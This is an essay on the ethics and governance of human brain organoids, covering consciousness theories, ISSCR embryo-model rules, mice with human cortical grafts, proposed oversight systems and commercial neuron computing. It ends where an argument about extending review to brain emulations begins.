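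The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Croxford and Bayne deliberately leave out organoids with senses or a means of acting. Wood and colleagues focus mainly on future organoids with several connected regions, and say their argument does not apply to those that model only one. They do disagree about mature, multi-region organoids that have never had a body. Croxford and Bayne think such tissue is not a plausible candidate for consciousness, while Wood and colleagues think it might well be.

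Sergiu Pașca told Zimmer (2025) that attributing intelligence to cells in a dish was "ludicrous", but he still organised the Asilomar meeting on the field's ethics. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun planned to warn the meeting about large arrays of organoids built for computing, which he thought might spontaneously gain some features of a human brain.

### How rival theories rank the same tissue

The choice of theory can change which organoid seems most worrying. Integrated information theory measures how much information a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. In its strongest version, even a very simple system can have some consciousness. Global workspace theory is more demanding because it requires information to spread across many specialised regions. The temporal theory of consciousness, which concerns how the brain keeps track of its surroundings, requires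 signals from the body and the outside world. The table shows how these theories and the midbrain theories apply to three kinds of tissue, none of which has a body.

| Theory | Large cortical organoid | Assembloid with many connected regions but no brainstem | Small organoid with a working brainstem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information (strong version) | Some consciousness | Possibly more, if well integrated | Some consciousness |
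| Global workspace | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| Midbrain theories | No | No | Likely |
| Temporal theory | No | No | No |

The strong version of integrated information theory implies that the large cortical organoid is conscious to some degree, but this is not a serious prospect on any of the other theories. Birch excludes the strong version from his reasonable range as too speculative. It also implies that a kidney organoid has some form of consciousness, and it does not yet explain what would make an experience pleasant or unpleasant. Supporters of the theory would object to its exclusion, so the boundary of the reasonable range is open to dispute.

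In debates about animals, scientists who emphasise the midbrain usually attribute feelings to more species than those who emphasise the cortex. Cortical organoids reverse this pattern, since midbrain theorists are the sceptics about them and cortex theorists have more reason to worry. A committee drawn entirely from either group would therefore miss some of the tissue that the other considered most important.

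An organoid with many connected regions, a working brainstem, and a body or another environment that it can sense and influence would rank at or near the top under every theory in the table. No such organoid exists yet, but the theories differ least on this case, so a committee could give that combination of features the strictest review without first deciding which theory is right.

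## Time limits, checkpoints and stopping rules

Living tissue may change for months after a committee approves an experiment on it, so some rules also apply while the work is under way. A time limit sets when the work must end. A checkpoint is a preset point at which researchers pause until reviewers let them continue. A stopping rule specifies what would end the work early. The ISSCR sets none of these for organoids in a dish, but it has versions of them for embryos, embryo models and animals that carry human cells.

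### Embryo models before 2025

Embryo models imitate different stages of early development. A blastoid, for example, resembles the hollow ball of cells that a human embryo forms about five days after fertilisation. A gastruloid resembles parts of an embryo at the later stage when its head-to-tail layout appears. These models are useful because donated embryos are scarce and some countries forbid research on them.

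In 2021 the ISSCR divided embryo models into two groups. Integrated models, which needed full review under Category 2, contained the cells that give rise to the body, together with all the main supporting tissues, including the cells that form the placenta. Non-integrated models lacked at least one of those supporting tissues, and researchers only had to report them under Category 1B. The society's main worry was that a model with placenta-forming cells might one day be able to implant in a uterus.

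*Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen et al., 2025) explains why an ISSCR working group gave up the distinction between integrated and non-integrated models. In 2021 few models had been published, most were made from mouse cells, and blastoids were the only human models that counted as integrated. Researchers then built human models that skipped the blastoid stage and imitated the embryo after implantation. Some mouse models went on to form the beginnings of a nervous system and a heart. Placenta-forming cells turned out to be unnecessary for this kind of organised development, so a sophisticated model could escape full review because it lacked them.

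The ISSCR took a missing part as a sign that an embryo model could not develop very far, and that reasoning failed within four years. Experts may be right when they say that an organoid cannot feel because it lacks a thalamus or a body, but their reasoning is much the same.

### The 2025 rules for embryo models

Since August 2025, the ISSCR has required full review of every organised, three-dimensional embryo model, whatever supporting tissues it contains. The table lists some of the working group's examples.

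| Model | What it imitates | 2021 category | 2025 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placental (trophoblast) organoid | Tissue that forms the placenta | 1A | 1A |
| Flat patterned colony | Layout of cells in an embryo after implantation | 1B | 1A |
| Gastruloid | Parts of an embryo after implantation | 1B | 2 |
| Blastoid | Whole embryo at about five days | 2 | 2 |

The update exempted flat colonies but made the rules stricter for neuruloids, which imitate the formation of the embryo's first nervous tissue and which Clark and colleagues list alongside gastruloids. A cortical organoid that has matured for two years is still exempt. Treating neuruloids and cortical organoids differently makes sense only because the embryo-model rules are based on how closely something resembles an embryo, not on whether it might feel anything.

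The ISSCR wants the depth of review to be proportionate to the model's complexity. It does not define complexity here either, but it says researchers must explain why a less complex model would not do. A committee can assess that explanation without a scale of complexity, because it only has to compare the proposed model with a simpler one.

Researchers must also propose a time limit related to the developmental milestones they want to study, and report regularly to the committee. The committee can consider an extension only if the researchers have kept it up to date. The ISSCR rules out open-ended culture. Lewis and Holm interpret these provisions as requiring a new review for each extension.

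Suppose a team wants to study how heart tissue first forms. The committee might ask why a gastruloid would not be enough, then approve a more complete model until the first cells start to beat. If the team later wanted to follow the heart for another week, it would have to show what it had found so far and why the extra week was necessary, so the committee would be judging an actual model instead of a prediction about one.

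The system's weakness is that nobody has explained what the time limits are for. Lewis and Holm point out that neither the guidelines nor the working group connected the limits to the ISSCR's own ethical principles. This matters most when a team asks for more time. A committee that does not know what a limit is meant to prevent has no principled way to decide whether to allow another week, and may grant the request simply because the science is good.

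Lewis and Holm also warn committees against relying too heavily on animal evidence when they consider extensions. Early development differs between species, so if monkey embryo models failed to develop after implantation, a committee could be wrong to conclude that human ones were safe to grow for longer. And a biological finding alone cannot determine what researchers ought to do.

The ISSCR also prohibits transferring a human embryo model to a human or animal uterus, or growing one toward viability in an artificial womb, and no committee can extend these limits. Clark and colleagues proposed the ban on artificial wombs partly because some commercial groups were raising the possibility of using them.

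### The 14-day limit on human embryos

The limit for real human embryos is much simpler. Under the ISSCR guidelines, a committee can approve growing an embryo in a dish until 14 days after fertilisation or until the primitive streak forms, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks the future head-to-tail axis. Supporters of the limit often note that an embryo at this stage does not yet have a nervous system, and that after about this point it can no longer split into twins.

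The 14-day rule ends an embryo experiment at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak criterion covers embryos that develop unusually fast, and the age limit covers those that develop too slowly or abnormally to form a streak. The same design could help with brain organoids, since their age alone is a poor guide to maturity and a rule based only on a visible feature would work only if someone checked for it.

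A fixed line is also the same for every laboratory and easy to check, and a researcher cannot argue that a particular project deserves a few more days. The disadvantage is that the line stays in place even when crossing it would be valuable. Researchers know little about the weeks just after implantation, when many pregnancies fail, and the 14-day limit prevents them from studying most of this period in real embryos. Embryo models do not have the same limit, and Clark and colleagues cite human blastoids grown for up to 21 days.

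For a long time the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive that long. The ISSCR says longer culture is still not feasible but may be soon, so it has called on national academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions about it. If a country's public broadly supports longer culture and its laws permit it, a committee could then consider whether a particular project justifies going past 14 days.

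This procedure separates two decisions that the embryo-model rules leave to the same committee. The public and legislators first decide whether the general limit can move, and only then does a committee decide whether a particular project needs the extra time. This is slow, but it prevents a series of reasonable-looking extensions from moving the limit without anyone deciding to move it.

### Checkpoints for human–animal embryos

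A chimeric embryo contains cells from two species. Some researchers put human stem cells into an animal embryo and transfer it to an animal's uterus, for example to study whether a pig could grow a human organ. Nobody can reliably predict where the human cells will go, and they might spread to the brain as well as form the intended organ.

The ISSCR therefore tells researchers to proceed in steps, stopping at well-defined points during development to check how many human cells there are and which tissues contain them. They may consider a full pregnancy only after these checks, and only if the research justifies one. For example, a team might end the first pregnancies early, look for human cells in the fetal brains, and let later pregnancies continue longer if it found few or none.

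These checkpoints work well because the question at each one has a measurable answer. Human and animal cells have different DNA, so a laboratory can count each kind. The early experiments also provide evidence about the later ones before any animal is born. The ISSCR does not specify who decides whether the results are good enough to continue, although the committee that approved the project must also monitor it.

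Researchers can reduce the uncertainty about where human cells will end up by altering a gene so that the host embryo cannot form a particular organ and the human cells can form it instead. The ISSCR encourages such targeted methods but warns that they may not keep human cells out of the rest of the body. It still wants researchers to proceed step by step.

### Human cells in the brains of living animals

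For grafts into animals after birth, the ISSCR relies on observation during the study. Its main concern is that a modified animal may develop unexpected defects, as some genetically altered laboratory animals have. It lists four practices:

- **Baseline data:** researchers establish what is normal for the animal without human cells.
- **Data collection during the study:** they record any departure from what is typical of the species.
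- **Pilot studies:** they begin with a few animals to find out whether the graft affects welfare.
- **Monitoring with the power to act:** they report to an animal research committee that can change the experiment while it is running and, if necessary, withdraw animals from it.

This is the only one of the ISSCR's procedures described here that focuses on how the research subject is doing. Unlike a fixed date, it also lets a committee respond to something nobody predicted. But it sets no time limit and no dates on which the committee must reconsider the project. It works only if a problem produces an observable change and the committee interprets that change correctly.

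### Mice with human tissue in place of cortex

An experiment that Konstantin Kaganovsky and colleagues at Stanford University published in *Nature* on 16 September 2026 is a difficult case for this procedure. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2022) describes putting human tissue into newborn rats whose own cortex was growing normally. Sergiu Pașca, the new study's senior author, says in NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026) that human neurons develop at least 20 times more slowly than mouse neurons. By the time human cells in a graft have grown a few millimetres, the animal's own neurons have taken most of the available connections.

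To keep mouse neurons from competing with the human tissue, the Stanford team deleted a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume. Soon after birth, the researchers placed four human cortical organoids in the empty space inside each skull. Each organoid had about 100,000 neurons, according to Cottier in *Transplanted human 'mini brains' mesh with mouse minds*, and within a few months the total had grown tenfold, to roughly four million. These took the place of about 14 million missing mouse neurons. Human nerve fibres spread through the mice's nervous systems as far as the spinal cord.

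The grafts also produced von Economo neurons, which scientists had never seen in organoids in a dish and which may be important for social behaviour. But the tissue did not form the orderly layers of a normal cortex. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich said the anatomical connections between graft and mouse were well documented, but the study had not shown that the two worked together.

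The researchers compared ordinary mice, mice without most of their cortex, and mice with the human graft, which they call xenocortical mice. The table combines results from NPR and the philosopher Andrea Lavazza's commentary, *When sentience becomes a moving target* (2026).

| Behaviour | Mice with human grafts |
|---|---|
| General movement | Broadly normal, with some differences in coordination |
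| Memory tasks | Better than mice without a cortex, but working memory was not fully normal |
| Contact with other mice | Better than mice without a cortex |
| Spontaneous behaviour | Between the other two groups |
| Pulling away from heat or touch | Similar to both other groups |
| Time in the centre of a dark chamber | Less than either other group |
| Standing on the hind legs | Less often than ordinary mice |

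Pașca thinks the human cells may be helping to restore some of the lost functions. That is a reasonable interpretation of the memory results, but the graft could also help indirectly, for example by supporting the surrounding mouse tissue. movetheneedle.news' *Inside the mice growing human brain tissue* (2026) notes that the researchers have not established which actions require the human cells. There is no evidence that the mice acquired any human-like ability.

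### How the researchers limited the study

The project had more oversight than the ISSCR asks for. The team obtained approvals for both animal and stem cell research and consulted ethicists beforehand. It also set up an external committee that included a patient representative. The researchers gave the mice extra food, weaned them late, and used anaesthesia and pain relief.

They also set themselves a time limit, which no ISSCR rule required. They ended the experiments when the human cells were about six months old, before the cells could form a connection that many researchers consider a hallmark of consciousness in human development. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University who served unpaid on the external committee, told NPR that she agreed with this decision.

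Stopping at a fixed age was a sensible precaution and is easy to check, but six months may not have been the right age. The connection in question is probably the one between thalamus and cortex, and six months roughly matches its timing in a human fetus. But the thalamus in these mice is their own and develops on a mouse's schedule. Schäfer notes that mouse neurons had already formed connections with the graft. The timing in human pregnancy may therefore be a poor guide to when such a connection could start working in a hybrid brain.

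Other thresholds would have been stricter. Six months is about 26 weeks, which exceeds Koplin and Savulescu's 20-week threshold if the graft matured at the normal human pace. Birch's brainstem rule might apply even earlier, because these grafts grew fibres through a nervous system that had a working brainstem.

Farahany raised a different doubt about the limit, asking whether an animal that is developing consciousness might already have interests or rights that researchers should consider. Many philosophers would answer that something that has never been conscious cannot be harmed by staying that way. That answer might be enough for an organoid in a dish, but not for the mouse, which was very likely conscious all along. The six-month limit was meant to prevent a new kind of experience that might come from the human tissue, and it did nothing about whatever the mouse could already feel.

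### When signs of distress become unreliable

Lavazza argues that researchers should not treat sentience in these animals as a fixed property of the species. Losing most of the cortex may change what a mouse can feel, and so may the graft as it matures. He describes three possibilities: the animal might suffer more than an ordinary mouse, suffer as much as before but lose the usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret.

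The main argument can be set out in steps:

1. An animal research committee decides whether to change or stop a study mainly by looking for signs of distress.
2. Scientists learned what those signs mean by studying animals with ordinary brains.
3. A xenocortical mouse lacks some of the brain tissue that may help to produce both suffering and its outward signs, and the human tissue in its place keeps changing.
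4. The usual signs may therefore stop matching what the animal feels, and the mismatch may grow during the study.
5. A committee that waits for the usual signs could underestimate the harm.

The third step has good support. Human cortical neurons take years to mature, compared with a few weeks for mouse neurons, according to The Transmitter's *In vivo veritas*. A mouse usually lives for about two years, so a human graft would still be maturing when the animal died of old age. Researchers therefore could not assess the animal at any one stage and assume that the result would remain valid.

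The fourth step is only a possibility so far, but the existing tests cannot rule it out. All three groups of mice pulled away from heat and touch in similar ways, but the spinal cord can produce this reflex without the brain. The mice would probably have reacted the same way whether they felt more pain, less pain or none.

Lavazza reports that Farahany and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have drawn attention to two other results. The xenocortical mice avoided the centre of a dark chamber more than either comparison group, and stood on their hind legs less often than ordinary mice. Researchers usually regard both as possible signs of anxiety. Neither proves that the mice were distressed, and the second might reflect poorer coordination instead. But this uncertainty supports the argument, because it means that standard behavioural tests are already hard to interpret in these animals.

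Lavazza, like Farahany and Seth, proposes that researchers monitor the animals at intervals fixed before the study begins. All three want oversight committees to have authority to require changes, pause the study or end it if the familiar signs become less reliable. Lavazza adds that the stopping criteria should become more cautious as the graft matures.

These proposals are close to the ISSCR's procedure, which already provides for monitoring and for committees that can intervene. One difference is that they fix the dates of reviews in advance. Under continuous monitoring, people may record every small change without ever asking whether the measurements still mean what they did at the start. For a six-month study, a committee might therefore schedule reviews at two, four and five months, and require the team to justify its welfare tests again each time.

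The more important difference is the reason for stopping. A committee normally stops an animal experiment because it has found evidence of serious suffering. Under this proposal, it could also stop one because it could no longer tell whether the animals were suffering. Scientists are never certain what a mouse feels, so a committee that applied this standard strictly would approve very little. It would be more workable for the committee to pause the study if its tests became clearly less informative than they are for ordinary mice.

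To apply even that version, researchers need a way to check the signs. They could give an animal pain relief and see whether its behaviour changes, or give it the drug in only one of two chambers and later see which chamber it prefers. If a mouse that seemed untroubled consistently preferred the drug chamber, it might be in pain that the usual signs don't show. But the choice test relies on memory, which losing the cortex impairs, so a negative result would be weaker evidence against pain in these mice than in others.

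Lavazza also thinks committees should begin counting the harm earlier, so that the severity of the experiment includes the deliberate loss of the cortex as well as the surgery and testing that follow. They should also count the animals used up by the breeding programme, not only those that receive grafts. The researchers killed most of the littermates with a normal cortex so that the modified mice would face less competition for resources.

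### The case for doing the work

The researchers' main justification is that there are few other ways to study the developing human brain. Pașca told Dolan (2026), in *Scientists replace mouse cortex with human brain tissue to study neurological disorders*, that many neurological and psychiatric conditions begin during development, when researchers have little access to living human brain tissue, and that ordinary animals cannot fully reproduce human genetics. Many people might benefit from the research. According to Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026), more than one in 100 adults has schizophrenia, and one in 218 American children has profound autism and needs care around the clock.

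The team demonstrated the method by studying oxygen deprivation around birth, which can cause cerebral palsy (The Transmitter, *Human brain organoids flourish in emptied mouse cortex*, 2026). Ordinary mice tolerate low oxygen well, so they are a poor model of this injury. When the researchers exposed xenocortical mice to low oxygen, the human tissue showed a strong injury response that was not apparent in nearby mouse tissue, and the animals had trouble walking. An organoid in a dish could have shown the damage to the cells, but not its effect on movement.

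Other scientists disagree about how much the method will add. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research told the German branch of the Science Media Centre that nobody can yet tell whether the hybrid tissue reproduces real properties of the human brain or only resembles it superficially. He rated its importance for basic research as moderate. Alysson Muotri of the University of California, San Diego, told Cottier that the activity of the human neurons is hard to separate from that of the mouse's, and that he would rather bet on a fully human system.

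These scientific doubts also affect the ethical judgement, because a committee must weigh the harm to the animals against what people are likely to learn. The oxygen experiment is a good reason to allow further work on injuries around birth. The case for studying schizophrenia or autism in these mice is weaker for now, because nobody has shown that the grafts reproduce the relevant features of either condition. A committee could reasonably approve the work one disease at a time and review the results before extending it.

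Lavazza also rejects the common argument that organoids reduce the use of animals, because in this study they led to a new kind of laboratory animal. He does not think the researchers broke the principle of replacing animals where possible, but he thinks a committee should not assume that a project using organoids will spare any animals.

### Longer-lived animals

In 2022 Stanford asked the bioethicist Hank Greely to assess the ethics of the rat experiment. He thought existing oversight was adequate but that people would have to reassess the issues as the science developed, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford scientists grow human brain cells in rats*. The xenocortical mice are the kind of development he had in mind, and the team that made them has recommended continued ethical scrutiny of future experiments.

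Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute, a brain research centre in Seattle, was not involved in the mouse study and considers the method powerful. She told NPR that using it in larger and longer-lived animals would raise further considerations, "if not concerns". Primates are the most worrying case because their neurons mature at a pace closer to that of human neurons, which would reduce the mismatch between graft and host. The Transmitter's *Is it time to worry about brain chimeras* describes a primate brain populated by human neurons as still infeasible and prohibited by many laws and regulations, but no longer out of the question.

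A mouse's short life limits how mature a human graft can become, even if researchers set no limit. A macaque can live for more than 20 years, which would give grafted human neurons time to mature fully. People would therefore have to set and enforce any limit on the graft's development.

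## Monitoring the field and enforcing the rules

A review trigger has no effect unless someone notices that tissue has met it. Suppose a laboratory finds that one of its organoids has started switching every few hours between two patterns of activity that resemble sleep and waking. If brainstem tissue is driving the switching, the organoid may have become a sentience candidate under Birch's rule. But it is still in the ISSCR's Category 1A, so the researchers do not have to tell a specialised committee. They might publish the finding a year later, when other laboratories are already growing the same tissue. To prevent this, someone outside the laboratory must learn of the change and have the authority to respond.

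### Reviewing one project and watching a field

A review committee judges whether a particular experiment is justified, while field monitoring tracks what all laboratories together can do. One laboratory might keep organoids alive for years while a second connects thalamic tissue to cortex. A third might get brainstem tissue to regulate neighbouring tissue, and a fourth might connect an organoid to a robot. Each university's committee would see a modest advance on published work. Someone following all four laboratories could see that a fifth might soon combine these advances, and could ask what review the combination needed before anyone tried it.

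Nobody currently has the job of monitoring research on lab-grown brain tissue and enforcing rules for it. In *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, Stanford law professor Henry Greely tells Lius that some boards protect human subjects and others protect laboratory animals, but no system looks at "the organoids as organoids".

American stem cell committees partly fill the gap. Kate MacDuffie of the University of Washington says in The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?* that some now review all neural organoid work. But many committees are short of resources, and some institutions have none. The committees also have no organised way to share information, so two universities could treat the same experiment differently without knowing it.

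### The call for a permanent process

In 2024 Greely, the neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca and 15 colleagues met to write ethical recommendations for organoid research. According to Lius, they came to wonder whether they had the knowledge or the legitimacy to do so. On 6 November 2025 the 17 instead published a proposal in *Science*, *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid research* (Pașca, Arlotta and colleagues, 2025), which called for a continuing international process to monitor and advise the field.

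The *Science* paper describes a process that would collect and share information about the research, encourage researchers and the public to discuss it, and offer guidance when necessary. Either an existing organisation or a new one could run it. Four days after the paper was published, about 70 people met at Asilomar to consider what such a system should look like. The conference report came out in September 2026.

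Participants at the Asilomar Conference found a different weakness in each existing form of oversight. University committees respond to the proposals they receive and cannot follow the whole field. One working group said, "We don't know how much neural organoid research is being done." The ISSCR updates its guidelines infrequently, and several participants doubted that it had the expertise to deal with sentience. The National Academies produce a study only when someone pays for it, and may never write another on organoids. Their 2021 committee had already found that no national body in the United States was responsible for this kind of review.

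Critics are right that the ISSCR has been slow on organoids, but a professional society can move faster. The ISSCR rewrote its rules for embryo models within four years, after new experiments showed that the old categories did not work. It could do the same for neural organoids if its members considered the matter urgent.

Human genome editing shows why participants wanted a permanent process. From 2015, several national and international bodies studied the ethics of changing genes that children would inherit. They produced useful but overlapping advice, and then attention moved elsewhere. One benefit of the duplication was that when one body became inactive, others carried on.

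### What the Asilomar participants wanted

The conference report lists five functions for an oversight system:

- monitor the field for new capabilities
- bring scientists, ethicists, patients and others together regularly
- write practical guidance and keep it current
- advise and train local committees
- find out what the public thinks, and explain the research

Monitors would read publications, attend conferences and follow funding trends. They would also keep in touch with laboratories to learn about unpublished work. These contacts might be their most valuable source, because a published paper may describe an experiment that ended a year or more earlier.

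The advice to local committees would work like a hospital's ethics consultation service. A committee reviewing an unusual proposal could ask people who had seen similar cases elsewhere. Karola Kreitmair, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested to The Transmitter that the United States could have four to six such regional groups, alongside a standing international body.

Public engagement would also have to address beliefs that scientists consider implausible. In a 2021 survey of nearly 5,000 Americans, the sociologist John Evans found that 38 per cent thought an organoid could share the thoughts of the person who donated its cells. There is no scientific reason to think so, but a donor who believes it might object strongly to some experiments.

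The working groups generally preferred guidance to binding rules. Some participants thought the new body should be ready to recommend regulation if guidance failed, but should leave regulation to others. Collins writes in *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* that many attendees feared that setting "bright lines" while the science was changing quickly could deprive patients of new treatments.

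Evans told The Transmitter he thought a scientist who broke soft rules would not be in legal trouble, but that colleagues would ask why that person was ignoring the field's shared moral standards. Guo-li Ming, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, also favoured a flexible system but wanted it to limit research that aims to create organoids with consciousness-like states or the ability to feel pain.

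The conference did not decide whether to create a new organisation, who would choose its members or to whom it would answer. Its report proposes a process of two to three years to draft guidelines, build a monitoring system and design a permanent structure. A shorter summary of the Asilomar Conference calls for funding commitments of five to ten years and warns that momentum will be lost without them.

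The draft guidelines are supposed to cover animal welfare, donor consent, misuse, public communication and medical treatments. Academics are to discuss separately where to set thresholds for sentience, and the drafters should not normally wait for their conclusions. This order is sensible because tissue donors and animals with grafts already need protection. But the first guidelines could then appear without specifying which organoids need review for their own sake, and the monitors would not know which changes to report. A provisional list of warning signs would solve much of this problem, even if scientists later revised it.

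### Britain's plan for records and guidance

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended such a list for Britain in its May 2026 report. It found that British law leaves organoids without a clear regulator. The Human Tissue Act 2004 does not cover material that scientists grow from human cells outside the body. Parliament passed the Act after hospitals had kept patients' organs without proper consent.

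The Council wants the government to prepare options for later regulation. It did not ask Parliament to extend the law now, which it considers premature because organoids lack the complexity that might indicate a capacity for sentience. Legislation is slow, and a statute written for one technology can soon be out of date, so the Council suggests criteria that could bring several new biotechnologies under regulation when evidence shows a need.

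The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also recommends that every British research institution, academic or commercial, log all its neural organoid projects with its own research governance team. Researchers would update the entry if their plans changed, for example after an unexpected finding. The laboratory in the sleep-and-waking case above would probably have to amend its entry if the discovery changed its plans. Since the log would include both simple and complex organoids, institutions could start it before agreeing on a measure of complexity.

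Separate logs would not show how the whole field was developing. The Council sees a strong case for a national register, but no organisation is an obvious host for one, and nobody has the legal power to make laboratories contribute. It therefore recommends only that tissue banks, research institutions, funders and regulators meet to discuss how to collect the data. This is the weakest part of the plan, though local logs would preserve information that a later register could use.

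To guide reviewers, the Council wants a shared definition of sentience for organoids and a list of features that may indicate it. A listed feature would lead to closer ethical scrutiny, but would not mean the research was wrong or had to stop. The list would include experimental steps as well as characteristics of the tissue. Listing steps would be useful because a committee can read about them before the work begins, while a change in the tissue may appear only months later.

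The Council also makes recommendations on public trust, donors and animals. It asks funders to pay for research into British public attitudes, tissue banks to review their consent forms, the Home Office to update its 2016 guidance on human material in animals, and scientists to describe organoids accurately.

On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced a UK Stakeholder Alliance to write the guidance. According to the Council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, the members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority, the regulators of animal research and the British Neuroscience Association. Their best-practice guidance for Britain will probably cover consent, animal welfare and a shared understanding of sentience. They will also consider organoids linked to computers, which the ISSCR categories do not mention. The guidance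 will not have the force of law, and research institutions will still have to set up the logs themselves.

### How voluntary rules can bind

A rule that is not a law can still be a condition of getting funding, cells or a publication. Asilomar participants suggested enforcing rules through funders, journals and professional societies, and the Nuffield Council adds universities and tissue banks. The table shows how each could enforce a rule and why enforcement might fail.

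| Organisation | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Make ethics review a condition of a grant | Privately funded work escapes |
| University | Require researchers to log projects or obtain approval | Covers only its own researchers |
| Tissue bank | Refuse to supply cells for an unacceptable use | Researchers may find cells elsewhere |
| Journal | Refuse papers without proof of ethics review | Acts after the experiment is over |
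| Professional society | Make compliance a condition of membership | Scientists can work without joining |

These controls work best together. A university scientist who needs a public grant, cells from a bank and a paper in a major journal would find it hard to avoid all of them. Journals can also influence work before it begins, because researchers who know they will have to prove they had ethics review are more likely to seek it.

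The Nuffield Council heard that some British tissue banks feel unable to refuse requests from countries with lower standards of animal welfare. It recommends that they refuse if the stated use would be illegal in Britain or would fall short of accepted British ethical standards. But a bank can judge a request only by what the applicant tells it, and it has limited knowledge of what happens to the cells later.

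### Companies that rent out or sell living neurons

Businesses can avoid several of these controls. FinalSpark, the Swiss company that rents remote access to living cultures, runs a platform of 16 brain organoids. Cortical Labs in Melbourne, which trained the *Pong* culture, sells the CL1, a computer that contains human neurons on a silicon chip. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gives a price of $300 a week for online access.

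The business is growing quickly from a small base. Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* reports that Cortical Labs has 120 units in Melbourne and plans about 1,000 in Singapore. In August 2026 the company and its partners demonstrated a rack of 20 units there, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. The neurons in each unit live for up to six months. Hon Weng Chong, the company's founder, said the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application" and suggested uses such as drug discovery and fraud detection.

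There is no good evidence that these products can feel anything. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) says they are years or decades away from replacing ordinary computers. Oversight is difficult because a company may improve its cultures without publishing how. The Nuffield Council also notes that private research may lack an established process for ethics review.

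Renting divides responsibility too, because the company grows the tissue but a customer may decide what signals it receives and what it learns. A reviewer who inspected only the company's laboratory could miss an important change in how the customer was using the culture. The reviewer would also need to know whether software was linking the cultures in a rack, because 20 cultures that exchange signals raise different questions from 20 isolated ones.

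Funders and universities still have some leverage over Cortical Labs. The Australian government gave it a grant of 245,000 Australian dollars, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026), and the neurons in the Singapore rack grow at the National University of Singapore. The government could have made logging a condition of the grant, and the university could require ethics review before it supplies more cells. Neither could control a company that paid for everything itself, so covering every company would probably require a law.

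The Asilomar organisers will also have to involve these businesses. The published list of attendees includes nobody from FinalSpark or Cortical Labs, though the plan for the next stage calls for more industry participation. Cortical Labs has taken part in other ethical discussions. Its scientist Brett Kagan co-wrote a set of recommendations from a group that met in Singapore (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026, in *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*). But the group largely left out organoids linked to computers, preferring to agree on more basic principles first.

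### Countries with different rules

Ishida and colleagues warn that inconsistent laws encourage researchers to choose countries with fewer restrictions. The rules already differ a great deal. Germany allows research on embryonic stem cell lines only if they were created before May 2007, but does not apply that restriction to reprogrammed adult cells, so two nearly identical organoids can face different rules. In the United States, many restrictions are conditions of federal funding, so privately funded laboratories have more freedom.

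Zhou, Lei and Han (2025) report in *Charting bioethical frontiers* that China's national ethics committee issued guidelines specifically for organoids on 29 April 2025. The Nuffield Council believes these were the first of their kind anywhere. The guidelines call for specialised ethics committees and for several methods of checking neural organoids for signs of consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity. They do not give numerical thresholds, so a Chinese committee still has to decide which results should cause concern.

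Participants at Asilomar wanted an international system that respected such differences. Some countries, for example, treat research on non-human primates as a national priority, while others are banning it. Countries that disagree about what to allow could still share information about their laboratories' work. This would make it easier to notice when a company moves to the most permissive country, though it would not prevent the move.

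### The dispute over delay

Patient advocates at Asilomar spoke for families affected by conditions such as Rett syndrome, severe autism and Alzheimer's disease. They opposed delay but wanted oversight strong enough to prevent a scandal that could end public support. They also worried about clinics selling unproven organoid treatments to desperate families, as some already do with stem cells.

Ishida and colleagues also oppose an outright ban, partly because scientists might then use more animals. They would instead require stronger justification the closer research comes to producing sentience. They do not settle whether organoids should have their own statute or only non-binding guidelines.

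People who favour earlier action fear that a threshold could be crossed unnoticed. The Nuffield Council warns that if a worrying experiment came as a surprise, politicians might pass hasty, excessive laws. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun told NPR that guidelines and government oversight may be needed in the long term to keep organoid research from harming or horrifying people.

Some of this disagreement comes from treating all oversight as equally slow. Suppose that 300 laboratories each start four organoid projects a year, that logging a project takes one hour, and that a full review takes 20 hours of people's time. These figures are invented, but they show the difference in scale:

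- **Logging every project:** 300 × 4 × 1 = 1,200 hours a year
- **Fully reviewing every project:** 300 × 4 × 20 = 24,000 hours a year

Logging would take one-twentieth of the time. Whether to agree in advance on a response to warning signs is a harder question. Many Asilomar participants thought it wrong to prohibit research on the basis of speculation. But without an agreed response, the decision may fall to laboratories and companies that have invested in the tissue and would lose money by stopping.

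A compromise would be to agree now that certain signs lead to a short pause and an outside review, but leave the conclusion to the reviewers. Most laboratories would never have to pause. A company with paying customers would find pausing harder, so its contracts would need to allow for an interruption.

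## The argument for treating emulations like tissue

The case for extending the organoid guidelines' approach to emulations is an argument from consistency:

1. Brain tissue needs more review as it becomes more complex because it might come to feel, not because it is human.
2. Some emulations would share more of a working brain's organisation than any organoid complex enough to trigger review.
3. Given how little scientists know about consciousness, running on a computer does not rule out sentience.
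4. If people take precautions for one system because it has a realistic chance of feeling, they should take comparable precautions for any other system with such a chance.
5. Those emulations should therefore face review comparable to that of the tissue.

Step 4 is the least controversial. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They think only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. Nick Bostrom writes in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* that a being's moral status does not depend on how it came into existence. These principles concern what people would owe an emulation that could feel, not whether any emulation could.

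### Why brain tissue needs review

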